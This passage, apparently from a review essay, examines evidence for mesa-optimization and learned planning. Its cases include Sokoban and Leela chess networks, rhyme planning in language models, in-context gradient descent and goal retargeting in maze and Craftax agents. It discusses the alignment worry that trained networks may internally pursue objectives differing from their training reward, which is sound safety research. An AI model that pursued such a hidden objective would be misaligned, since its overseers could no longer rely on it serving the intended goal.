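The path channels are also better targets for intervention than the directions that probes find. Edits to the channels for box movement made the network take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of trials, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

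The Sokoban paper concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that the network it studies is one. It does not count in-context gradient descent as agentic behaviour. Its claim about the Sokoban network is based on the planning process and on what it describes as a learned value function in the path channels.

### Look-ahead in chess

Sokoban has no opponent, and its networks are small. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that plays at a much higher level. It combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that explores possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off this search and studied only the policy network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move, yet its rating on the chess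 site Lichess is above 2600.

Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that if a plain reinforcement-learning network could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally. Leela's network differs slightly from the kind they had in mind because it learned by imitating the results of an external search.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning first move. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb were least likely to explain success on these. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

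"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses activation patching to test whether the chess network Leela represents future moves. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preference but barely affected a weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

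Attention heads move information between squares, and one head in Leela often carries it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Leela computes about 1.5 million attention values for a position, and setting only the one for this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 values to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the relevant heads from carrying information away from the landing square of the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used. A probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

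Jenner and colleagues provide good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions, but not that it searches. They followed a single line of play and say they did not test whether Leela compares several. Their selection also favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These made up 83% of the puzzles, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

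### Later studies of the same chess network

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines. The landing square of the fifth move influenced the choice of the first in most kinds of puzzle, and there were weaker signs that the seventh did too. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from later moves when they form a similar pattern. This suggests a general mechanism, though it depends heavily on the type of position. For example, the head matters much more in puzzles that end in checkmate. The opponent's moves, second and fourth in the line, had no significant direct effect when they landed on squares not shared with other moves. This is odd for a search, which has to consider the opponent's replies.

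Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. So the network represents more than one possible future, which Jenner and colleagues had not shown. But this does not show that it scores the two lines and compares the results. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one of two equally likely moves tends to raise that of the other. Cruz says that the experiments cannot settle whether the network truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

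Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles they collected, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the full network played a different one.

With 15 layers, some intermediate answers could be right by luck, but when Sandmann and colleagues ran Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles, they found similar patterns. Probes could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The look-ahead seemed to work but to be overridden later in the network. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward step.

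The override seems to come from a learned preference for safe play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% of them the network played a quiet move instead. When steered to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same steering raised its solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, though it also made the network fail some puzzles it had solved before. The training procedure did not cause the override, since the external search would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move if these positions had come up in training.

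### The results set against the conditions

| Case | System and date | Candidates | Evaluation | Selection | Explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of best moves | Hypothetical | No | No | No | No |
| Bottle cap | Physical object | No | No | No | No |
| Guez and colleagues | Sokoban, three recurrent layers, 2019 | Unknown: behaviour only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bush and colleagues | Sokoban, 96 channels, 2025 | Yes: routes that replace one another | Suggestive examples | Edited plans change the route taken | Not tested |
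| Taufeeque and colleagues | Sokoban, 96 channels, released 2024, explained 2025 | Yes: competing paths | Partly: obstacles count, length does not | Yes: the stronger path suppresses the weaker | Claimed, but not separate from the paths |
| Jenner and colleagues | Chess, 109 million parameters, 2024 | One line only | Not shown | A future move affects the present one | Not tested |
| Cruz | Same chess network, 2025 | Two lines in some puzzles | Not shown | Disrupting one line favours the other | Not tested |
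| Sandmann and colleagues | Same chess network, 2025 | Correct line present | Not shown within a single pass | Later layers override the line | Not tested |

The Sokoban network analysed by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closest to meeting the definition, so it matters how one describes what it does. If breadth-first search, a standard method for finding routes, counts as search, it is hard to deny that the network searches too. Breadth-first search starts at one square and spreads outwards a step at a time. The network extends paths in a similar way, from both ends at once, and it also abandons blocked paths. Someone might object that it never lists complete plans and picks the best, but ordinary search algorithms often don't either. In breadth-first search, the first path to reach the target is a shortest one, so the algorithm never compares finished paths.

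"Search" is a fair description of what the network does, though not a very demanding one. The network keeps the successful path in memory, uses it to control pushes many steps later, and can withdraw a path that has failed. These features distinguish it from water spreading through a maze, which also reaches the exit first by the shortest channel but which nobody thinks is searching.

It is less clear whether the network evaluates routes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, because targets strengthen paths, obstacles weaken them, and the network follows the stronger path. But the training reward also includes a penalty of 0.1 per step, so a six-step route loses 0.6 and a ten-step route loses 1.0. Scores based on reward would reflect this difference, but the path activations don't track length at all. The network tends to take the shorter route because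 that route usually connects box and target sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two routes. Accidental biases, such as a stronger weight for "down" than for "right", break ties. So the network does compare routes, but mostly by whether they are open and how soon they connect box and target.

Besides its move probabilities, Leela outputs an explicit estimate of value, which predicts who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. The researchers obtained these values by giving the network each new position separately, as the external search would. If the network made the same comparison internally when choosing a move, it should have solved nearly all of these puzzles. Its failure suggests that its choice of move doesn't depend on such a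 comparison, at least in these positions.

No study in the table found an objective separate from the search. In a conventional chess program, a programmer can replace the scoring function without changing the search. In the Sokoban network, the same activations serve as the candidate paths, their scores and the final plan. The closest thing to an objective is a group of eight channels that mainly mark where the targets are. These channels carry information about the level, much as the cheese channels in the maze network carried information about the cheese, but they don't represent that boxes should end up on the targets. That preference seems to be spread across the weights that extend paths backwards from the targets.

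### Confirmation, or planning in a weaker sense

The evidence for mesa-optimization is better than the relabeling charge suggests. Hubinger and colleagues published both their definition and their expectation about chess years before anyone looked inside these networks, and the expectation could have failed. Jenner and colleagues took seriously the possibility that Leela relies on a huge collection of shallow rules, and finding no effect from future moves would have supported it. In Sokoban, researchers have identified the weights that extend paths, prune them and choose between them, although nobody designed the network to do this. The mismatch over path length also fits the theory, which allows a mesa-objective to differ from the reward used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues present the mismatch as a harmless example of such a difference.

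But these teams could have made nearly all their findings without the theory. Jenner and colleagues, for example, mention learned optimization only as a possible risk that networks like Leela could help people study. Looking ahead along one or two lines of play is also much less than a tree search. And because Leela learned by imitating a search, its training pushed it unusually strongly toward reproducing one.

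The missing objective is the more serious gap. Hubinger and colleagues worried about a network that searches competently for the wrong thing, which requires an objective that can differ from the intended one while the search still works. If the Sokoban network's preferences are part of the way its paths grow, it isn't clear what it would mean for the objective to change while the search stays the same. In that case, "mesa-optimizer" adds little to the description Taufeeque and colleagues already gave in terms of path channels and weights.

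On balance, the Sokoban results confirm that training can produce a network that generates candidate plans and selects among them. They confirm evaluation only in a minimal sense, and the claim to have found a full mesa-optimizer goes further than the evidence. The chess results support look-ahead, which is a weaker finding than search over plans. A better test would use a network trained to play under several scoring rules, with the current rule given at the start of each level. Researchers could look for activations that encode the rule and replace them with those for another. If the network then planned competently under the new rule, they would have found an objective separate from the search.

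## Planning and in-context optimisation in language models

Researchers use the language of optimization for two largely unrelated abilities of language models. They call it planning when a model settles on a rhyme and then writes a line that leads up to it, and some of them call it mesa-optimization when a model works out a rule from the examples in its prompt.

### A rhyme chosen before its line

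Language models write text one token (a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break) at a time. A model finishing a rhyming couplet could improvise, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could pick the rhyming word first and compose a line that leads to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers initially expected to find that it improvised.

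The researchers studied the model through a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates much of the model's computation. The transcoder has 30 million features, few of which are active at a time, and people can often tell what a feature stands for from the passages that activate it. The researchers worked backwards from "rabbit" to find the features that had contributed to the word. An important group was active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features active on the word "it" had activated features for rhymes with that sound, and these had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

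This tracing describes the model only indirectly, through the transcoder, so Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line also lost the original's comparison, because the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". The researchers also suppressed both candidate words and activated a feature for "green", making this edit at one position in the prompt at a time. Only the edit at the line break affected the final word.

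In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. This is weaker evidence about what Claude normally does than the suppression experiment, because the researchers supplied the word. After a first line ending in "light", Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. If Claude checks whether a candidate word rhymes, the check seems either to come before the stage where the researchers inserted the word or to have been overridden by the inserted feature.

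Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or Claude may not always plan. The researchers describe their case studies as existence proofs, and their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The result partly fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer. It shows that Claude has candidate words and that the choice between them shapes the output, but not how Claude scores them. In one respect it goes further than the Sokoban research. Researchers could replace Claude's target word and the model would still compose a sensible line leading to the new one, whereas in the Sokoban research nobody could separate an objective from the paths that served it. But the target word is part of a plan and matters for only one line. The standard that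 made "rabbit" a good choice, that it should rhyme and make sense, remains somewhere in the weights.

### Criteria that a model can fail

Lindsey and colleagues identified planning through examples, without defining it exactly. Other researchers then based their definitions on the Claude result, so any support for those definitions has to come from other models and tasks.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require two things of a feature before they count it as planning for a later word:

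- Future-token encoding: the later word is among the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes.
- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature early on changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later word, and the later word no longer appears.

The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions. Features that promote "habit" influenced the output only when the model was about to write that word. From this, the researchers concluded that the model had improvised the rhyme. A successful rhyme is therefore poor evidence of planning.

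The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. Eight tokens before the "1", when the model was about to write a comma, a feature promoting "1" was already active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and failed the task. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. They could not classify the other 36, for example because the later word already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense, so we can't infer from this experiment how common planning is.

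Before its developers trained it to follow instructions, this model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both the correct formula and an incorrect one, and suppressing the features for the incorrect formula led it to the right answer. This suggests that instruction training mostly improved the model's choice between plans it could already form.

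In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require more for planning than a representation that causes a later word. (Ameisen also worked on the Claude experiments.) They say a model plans forward if an internal representation of a word causes it to output that word at least two tokens later. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write words that prepare for that word. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin". But "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was called, so the model has not planned backward.

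Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" first if the next word is to be "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", which is more common. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

The 14-billion-parameter model had features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct. Where a model had failed, multiplying them by five greatly improved its choice of article, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters. Most of this influence passes through other features, including some that promote a particular article. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all the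 other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, so the "accountant" feature does not work mainly by promoting "an" directly.

### Why two teams disagree about couplets

To study rhyming, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first lines of 985 couplets. For each line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound, activated those for another, and let the model write the second line. The largest model normally rhymed about 60% of the time. With the features changed, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning.

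Researchers tested for backward planning by removing the last word from both the edited second line and the original one, then having the model complete each while they continued to push it toward the new rhyme. If the model had written the edited line to prepare for that rhyme, the line should have made the rhyme easier to reach, but it didn't. The models seemed to write most of a line without much preparation, and to use the end of the first line to find the sound they needed only after detecting that the second line was nearly over. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model did represent a particular word early enough to set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

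In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ick" and "-ain", they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in the other. They then added a multiple of this difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. One couplet began with a house built of "reddish brick", and without the edit the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After the edit toward "-ain", the second line ended "enduring sun and rain". Except in the weakest models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a normal rhyme did without the edit.

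That result alone does not distinguish planning from improvisation. In all 23 models the edit worked on the last word of the first line, but a model has to get the rhyme sound from that word whether or not it plans. A model that improvised, using the word only at the end of the second line, would also produce the new rhyme.

Maar and colleagues' other test is harder to pass by improvising. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Nothing in the remaining text, "And stood for years, enduring every", shows that the word has to rhyme with "brick". If the model still produces a word in "-ick" more often than chance, the words of the line must make such an ending more likely. This happened in every model. The rates were similar for edited lines, so the topic of the first line probably doesn't explain them. However, the edits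 may have introduced a topic of their own, since lines that rhyme with "night" tend to be about similar things.

The two tests of backward planning measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while it completed the line, which may have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue to the rhyme, so they could detect a weak effect, but doing better than chance is an easy standard to meet. Both results are consistent with slight preparation in many models and substantial preparation in few. Both teams also found that the signs of planning grew stronger with model size.

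### Size and the line break

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares probes at different positions in a couplet. If a model prepares its rhyme at the line break, a probe there should predict the rhyming word substantially better than a probe at the first word of the new line. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the difference was clearly above zero only for the largest model, and was indistinguishable from zero for smaller models of up to eight billion parameters. Probe results alone do not show whether a model uses the information the probe detects.

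Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to extend the Claude experiment to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. At each position in turn, he suppressed features for the natural rhyme and added one for another word. As in Claude, the edit worked at only one position, but this was the last token before the rhyming word, or in one case the token before that. Edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Unrelated features also had their greatest influence at the end of the prompt. An edit may therefore work at only one position because that position is close to the output, so the result is evidence of planning only if the position comes much earlier, as in Claude.

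He then edited the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. The edit had a strong effect, but only on the next token.

Jacopin had selected features that promote a word directly, so he might have missed features that represent a plan in another form. His last experiment avoided this problem by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect in about 1.4% of lines. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation of it.

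The replacement left the rhyming word of the earlier line in place, so a small model could still attend to it. That fits what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen, and also the result from Maar and colleagues, who could steer rhymes strongly from the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. It seems that some larger models gather rhyme information at the line break, while in smaller ones it mostly stays at the word to be rhymed.

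These criteria work as a definition because they separate planned lines from lucky ones, and several models failed them. However, interpretability researchers wrote them after seeing the Claude result and drew little on the theory of agents. Their findings support a concept of planning that covers a few tokens of text. Hubinger and colleagues would need further evidence of how a model scores its candidates, and by what standard, before they could cite these results as support for mesa-optimization.

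### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, although their weights stay the same. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this using an optimization procedure that nobody programs and that arises from ordinary training to predict the next token. As a transformer reads a sequence, it would fit a small temporary model to what it has read so far and use that model to predict what comes next.

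The fitting procedure they had in mind is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest. For example, suppose the prompt contains two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a new input, 3. The hidden rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. The temporary model is y = wx, with a single parameter w that starts at 0. Its error on the examples is

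L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²].

The gradient of this error (its slope as w changes) is 5w − 10, which equals −10 at w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w from 0 to 1, and the prediction for the new input becomes 3.

An attention layer can produce the same number without ever storing w. In such a layer, each earlier token offers a key and a value, and the current token has a query. In a simplified version called linear attention, the layer multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. Suppose that training has set the weights so that:

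1. each example's key is its input, 1 or 2;
2. each example's value is its output times the step size, 0.2 or 0.4;
3. the query is the new input, 3.

The layer then computes 0.2 × (1 × 3) + 0.4 × (2 × 3) = 3, which equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent. The two match for any numbers because the updated parameter and the layer's output are both sums over the examples.

A second layer can take another step if the first has also subtracted its predictions from the outputs of the two examples. The examples then carry the errors that remain, and the second layer treats these as the new outputs to be fitted:

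| | Parameter w | Remaining errors | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

One could describe the first layer more simply, as adding up the examples' outputs in proportion to how well their inputs match the new input. But calling the process "gradient descent" does more than rename this arithmetic, because it also leads to a prediction about the later layers. In this example, the errors should halve with each layer, and a researcher can check whether they do.

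### Whether language models learn this way

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that linear transformers which predict each token from the earlier ones can minimise squared errors in this way, but their proof does not establish that training will find the necessary weights. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) examines whether it does for a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, trained on sequences in which each item depends on earlier ones. It gives a condition on the data under which training produces the gradient step, and a second condition that must hold for the trained transformer to recover the true pattern behind the sequences. When the first condition fails, the trained transformer does not generally carry out ordinary gradient descent. The result therefore supports the hypothesis for data that meet the first condition and limits it for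 other data, and it covers only this very small network.

Unlike the linear attention in the example, attention layers in commercial language models usually convert the products of keys and queries into positive weights that add up to one. They also prevent each token from attending to later ones. With this restriction, the pair (1, 2) in the example could not take account of (2, 4), and its remaining error after one layer would be 1.8 instead of 1. From the second layer on, the construction would no longer match ordinary gradient descent exactly.

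Shen and colleagues (2023) argued against extending the gradient-descent explanation of in-context learning to real language models, because researchers had tested it mainly on transformers trained specifically to learn from examples in the prompt. Language models acquire this ability from ordinary text, and their weights lack some properties of the weights in the theoretical constructions. They then compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on natural text. The two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

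The order of the pairs is a natural thing to test, because it makes no difference in the calculation above. A defender can reply that the restriction on attention makes a transformer sensitive to order, and that some variants of gradient descent are too. The hypothesis then remains tenable only if its defenders specify which variant a language model uses, so that others can check whether that variant responds to order as the model does. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

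### Where mesa-optimization changed meaning

Von Oswald and colleagues took the term "mesa-optimization" from Hubinger and colleagues and used it to distinguish the process inside the transformer from the training process that people control. That distinction was part of the term's original meaning.

However, the objective is very different from that of a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, which might aim at some state of the world. The process in the example adjusts w to reduce the squared error on two pairs of numbers. Its objective involves nothing outside the prompt, and it can improve its score only by fitting the pairs better. Hubinger and colleagues worried about competent pursuit of the wrong objective, but the corresponding failure here is only a wrong answer to a regression problem, which the process will give if the pairs are misleading.

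The transformer also does not explicitly represent the objective, L(w). Its attention layers compute the updates and the remaining errors. A researcher writes down L(w) to explain why the updates have the form they do. Making the transformer minimise something other than squared error would generally require changing its weights.

The hypothesis that networks learn from examples in their context by gradient descent is exact. It has some support in small networks, but there is considerable doubt about whether it holds in large ones. It provides little evidence about mesa-optimization in the 2019 sense. The term is largely a new label here, since von Oswald and colleagues could have stated their whole hypothesis in terms of gradient descent and it would have made the same predictions.

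### Induction or the pursuit of ends

Alignment researchers have debated on a forum whether systems that learn in this way should count as mesa-optimizers. One argued that training on text already produces a mesa-optimizer, which performs induction on whatever is in the prompt. He compared it to Solomonoff induction with a good built-in sense of which patterns are likely. Another hesitated to use the term and suggested "mesa-induction" for systems that only form expectations. She granted that good reasoning in principle involves some agency, especially when time is short, because a reasoner has to decide what to think about. But she thought it still made sense to distinguish systems that predict from systems that pursue goals.

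She was also unconvinced by findings of planning, because a planned word could be part of a prediction. A good forecaster of poems would expect a poet to be heading for a particular rhyme and would use this expectation to forecast the words leading up to it. If someone changed the expected rhyme from "rabbit" to "habit", the forecast for the rest of the line would change too. The experiments on Claude show that the representation of the planned word influences the text. This would be true whether the model is forecasting a poet's words or wants its line to end in "rabbit", so the experiments fit both descriptions equally well.

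The first researcher accepted the term "mesa-induction". He still regarded induction as a restricted type of optimisation, but he had not meant to imply agency and supposed that the other researcher associated the word "mesa-optimizer" with agency. This disagreement was mostly about words. Induction is optimisation in the sense that a system selects hypotheses that fit the evidence, and the regression example shows how this can work. But readers of the 2019 theory expect a mesa-optimizer to act on its objective, so "mesa-induction" avoids a false impression and has no drawback. The two researchers also disagreed about which idealised method of induction, if any, a language model approximates. An experiment could help answer this question, because different methods favour different patterns when the evidence is limited.

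Algorithm Distillation is a harder case, because the model becomes more successful at a task within the prompt. The method records how a reinforcement-learning algorithm's behaviour improves over many episodes, then trains a transformer to predict each next action from the history before it. Given a new task, the transformer improved from one episode to the next while its weights stayed fixed. In some cases it needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned to imitate. Some of the tasks had rare rewards, and in some the transformer saw only images.

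This is closer to the original meaning of mesa-optimization than regression is, because the transformer's actions have consequences and over time it comes to choose actions that earn more reward. Commenters on an alignment forum disagreed about how much this proves. One called the transformer a proof of concept for a powerful mesa-optimizer, and took it as evidence that current types of network could easily end up with the wrong objective. Another agreed that a model trained to imitate agents can learn to behave like one, but saw no evidence that a model trained for other purposes would suddenly develop an internal agent. The developers had built the improvement across episodes into the training data, so the result shows what a network can learn when its training pushes it in that direction. The same is true of Leela, which learned chess by imitating a search.

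Another commenter pointed out that the usual worry is about a system that gives up reward in early episodes to gain more in later ones, and did not think the experiment provided evidence of this. Such behaviour would be hard to recognise, because a learner that explores also loses reward at first, and the transformer learned from the records of such a learner. An experimenter would need a task in which giving up early reward leads to more reward later, but the original algorithm would never give it up. If the transformer did so anyway, imitation alone would not explain its behaviour.

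## Goals as internal representations

The Sokoban studies found candidate plans and a way of choosing between them, but no separate objective that the plans served. Anyone looking for an objective in other networks first has to decide what would count as finding one, because researchers use the word "goal" for at least three things. Suppose a warehouse robot reliably takes crates to loading bay 7. Its network might contain any of these:

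- Target representation: some of the activations encode where the crate has to go.
- Stored objective: one part of the network scores possible outcomes, for example giving 10 points for a crate in bay 7 and taking off 4 if the crate breaks on the way. The rest of the network picks actions that lead to high scores.
- Disposition: the network has many learned responses, such as turning left at the end of aisle C, which together bring crates to bay 7. No part of it encodes the bay or scores an outcome.

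On an ordinary day the robot makes the same deliveries in all three cases, but its response to an edit would differ. If an experimenter changes the encoded location to bay 3, a robot with a target representation should go to bay 3 and find a way round any shelves in its path. This edit shouldn't affect how it handles fragile crates. To change that, the experimenter would have to edit a stored objective. A crate that is certain to break is worth delivering when the penalty for breakage is 4 points, because 10 − 4 = 6, but not when it is 12, because 10 − 12 = −2. Raising the penalty should therefore change the robot's choices in many situations at once, without further training. A robot with only a disposition has no single part that an experimenter could edit to produce either change. Deleting its response at aisle C would make it miss that turn and leave its other responses unchanged.

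A network can combine these, for instance by encoding a target and approaching it through learned responses. Any conclusion that a network has only a disposition is provisional, because it depends on researchers having looked for the other two and not found them.

### Retargeting as a prediction

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposed using such edits to align an AI. Researchers would find the AI's internal search process and its internal concept of what people want it to pursue, then set the search to pursue that concept. They would still have to choose a good goal, but would no longer have to worry that training had produced a different one. The proposal assumes that the AI has concepts people can recognise and that its search can work towards many different goals.

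The second assumption, that search and goal are separate parts of a network, is testable. If it is true, replacing only the goal should redirect the network's behaviour and leave it as competent as before. The prediction fails if the edit has no effect, or if the network pursues the new goal less competently than the old one.

Commenters on Wentworth's proposal expected it to fail in the second way. Search is slow without shortcuts, and training favours shortcuts that suit the goal it rewards. The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible moves but relies on specialised rules to judge whether a position is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible could easily change the goal of the search, but those rules and its table of solved endgames would then be useless.

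Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. A maze-solving program can estimate its distance from any square by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line, and the estimate is useful whichever square is the goal. He also pointed out that people can take on jobs as different as finding housing for 13 visitors at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. One critic accepted that a trained network could work this way, but still expected most systems to be tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller part. They disagree about how much of a network's skill is tied to one goal, which researchers can measure by comparing its competence before and after an edit.

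### What moved in the maze network

The maze network comes closest to confirming the prediction. Mini and colleagues could send the network to many parts of a maze by editing one activation. Their mazes have no loops, so each square has only one direct route from the start, and the network has to navigate to get there. Fixed responses that led to the top-right corner would not have taken it to those other parts of the maze.

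The edit worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, where the unedited network also rarely went. It raised the chance of a direct walk to the target at every distance, but the average score of 0.647 is a probability per step. If a target ten steps away had that score, the chance of walking straight to it would be 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. The network might still arrive after a detour, but this is some way short of competent pursuit.

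In other experiments, Mini and colleagues copied the activations of the cheese channels from mazes with the cheese in various places. When the cheese had been near the top right, the network went to the corresponding square. When the cheese had been far from there, the network ignored the copied location, as it often ignores real cheese in such places. These results indicate that the edit changes where the network represents the cheese as being, but not how it chooses between the cheese and the corner, which a stored objective would have to govern.

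The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector represented how strongly the network was drawn to cheese, adding it should have strengthened the attraction. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results fit a representation of the cheese's location better than a representation of its value.

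A second vector looks more like a preference. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that the top-right square the network could reach was higher up, then took the difference in activations between the altered maze and the original. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so. They suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner. But given how they computed the vector, it may only encode that a path to the corner exists.

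The choice between cheese and corner may be a learned response. It depends partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after controlling for the number of steps, which is all an efficient planner would need. The researchers concluded that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it. The evidence is thin, because leaving straight-line distance out of their statistical model lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%.

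The results confirm a limited form of retargeting. The network represents a target location, and researchers can change it to other locations. They have not shown that they can make the network avoid cheese or collect something else, which would require changing an objective.

### Reflexes in an open-ended game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* found that editing a Sokoban network's plans changed what it did. Its first author, Thomas Bush, later tested Wentworth's idea on a different network. In *Searching for Goals*, he trained a transformer with about five million parameters for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements. Bush chose Craftax because having so many subgoals might encourage the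 network to develop a general ability to reason towards whichever one was current.

Bush first looked for goals in the agent's activations. Linear probes predicted with high accuracy which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing, but so did probes that received only the agent's observation of the game. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. Bush infers that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The probe results alone don't support this, because if the likely goal can be inferred from the screen and the inventory, a probe on the activations will succeed whether or not the agent also represents the goal explicitly. The failure of steering is better evidence, though it covers only linear vectors for the candidate goals.

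He then looked in the weights. He trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. From each copy he took the weights that had changed most and put them into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

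This is retargeting in the sense that a small edit redirects competent behaviour. But Wentworth's prediction is about inserting a new goal that an existing search then pursues. Here the extra training may have taught the agent how to hunt cows as well as to prefer hunting them, and the transplanted weights would carry both the skill and the preference. Each new goal also needed its own training run, so nobody could use the method to insert an arbitrary goal.

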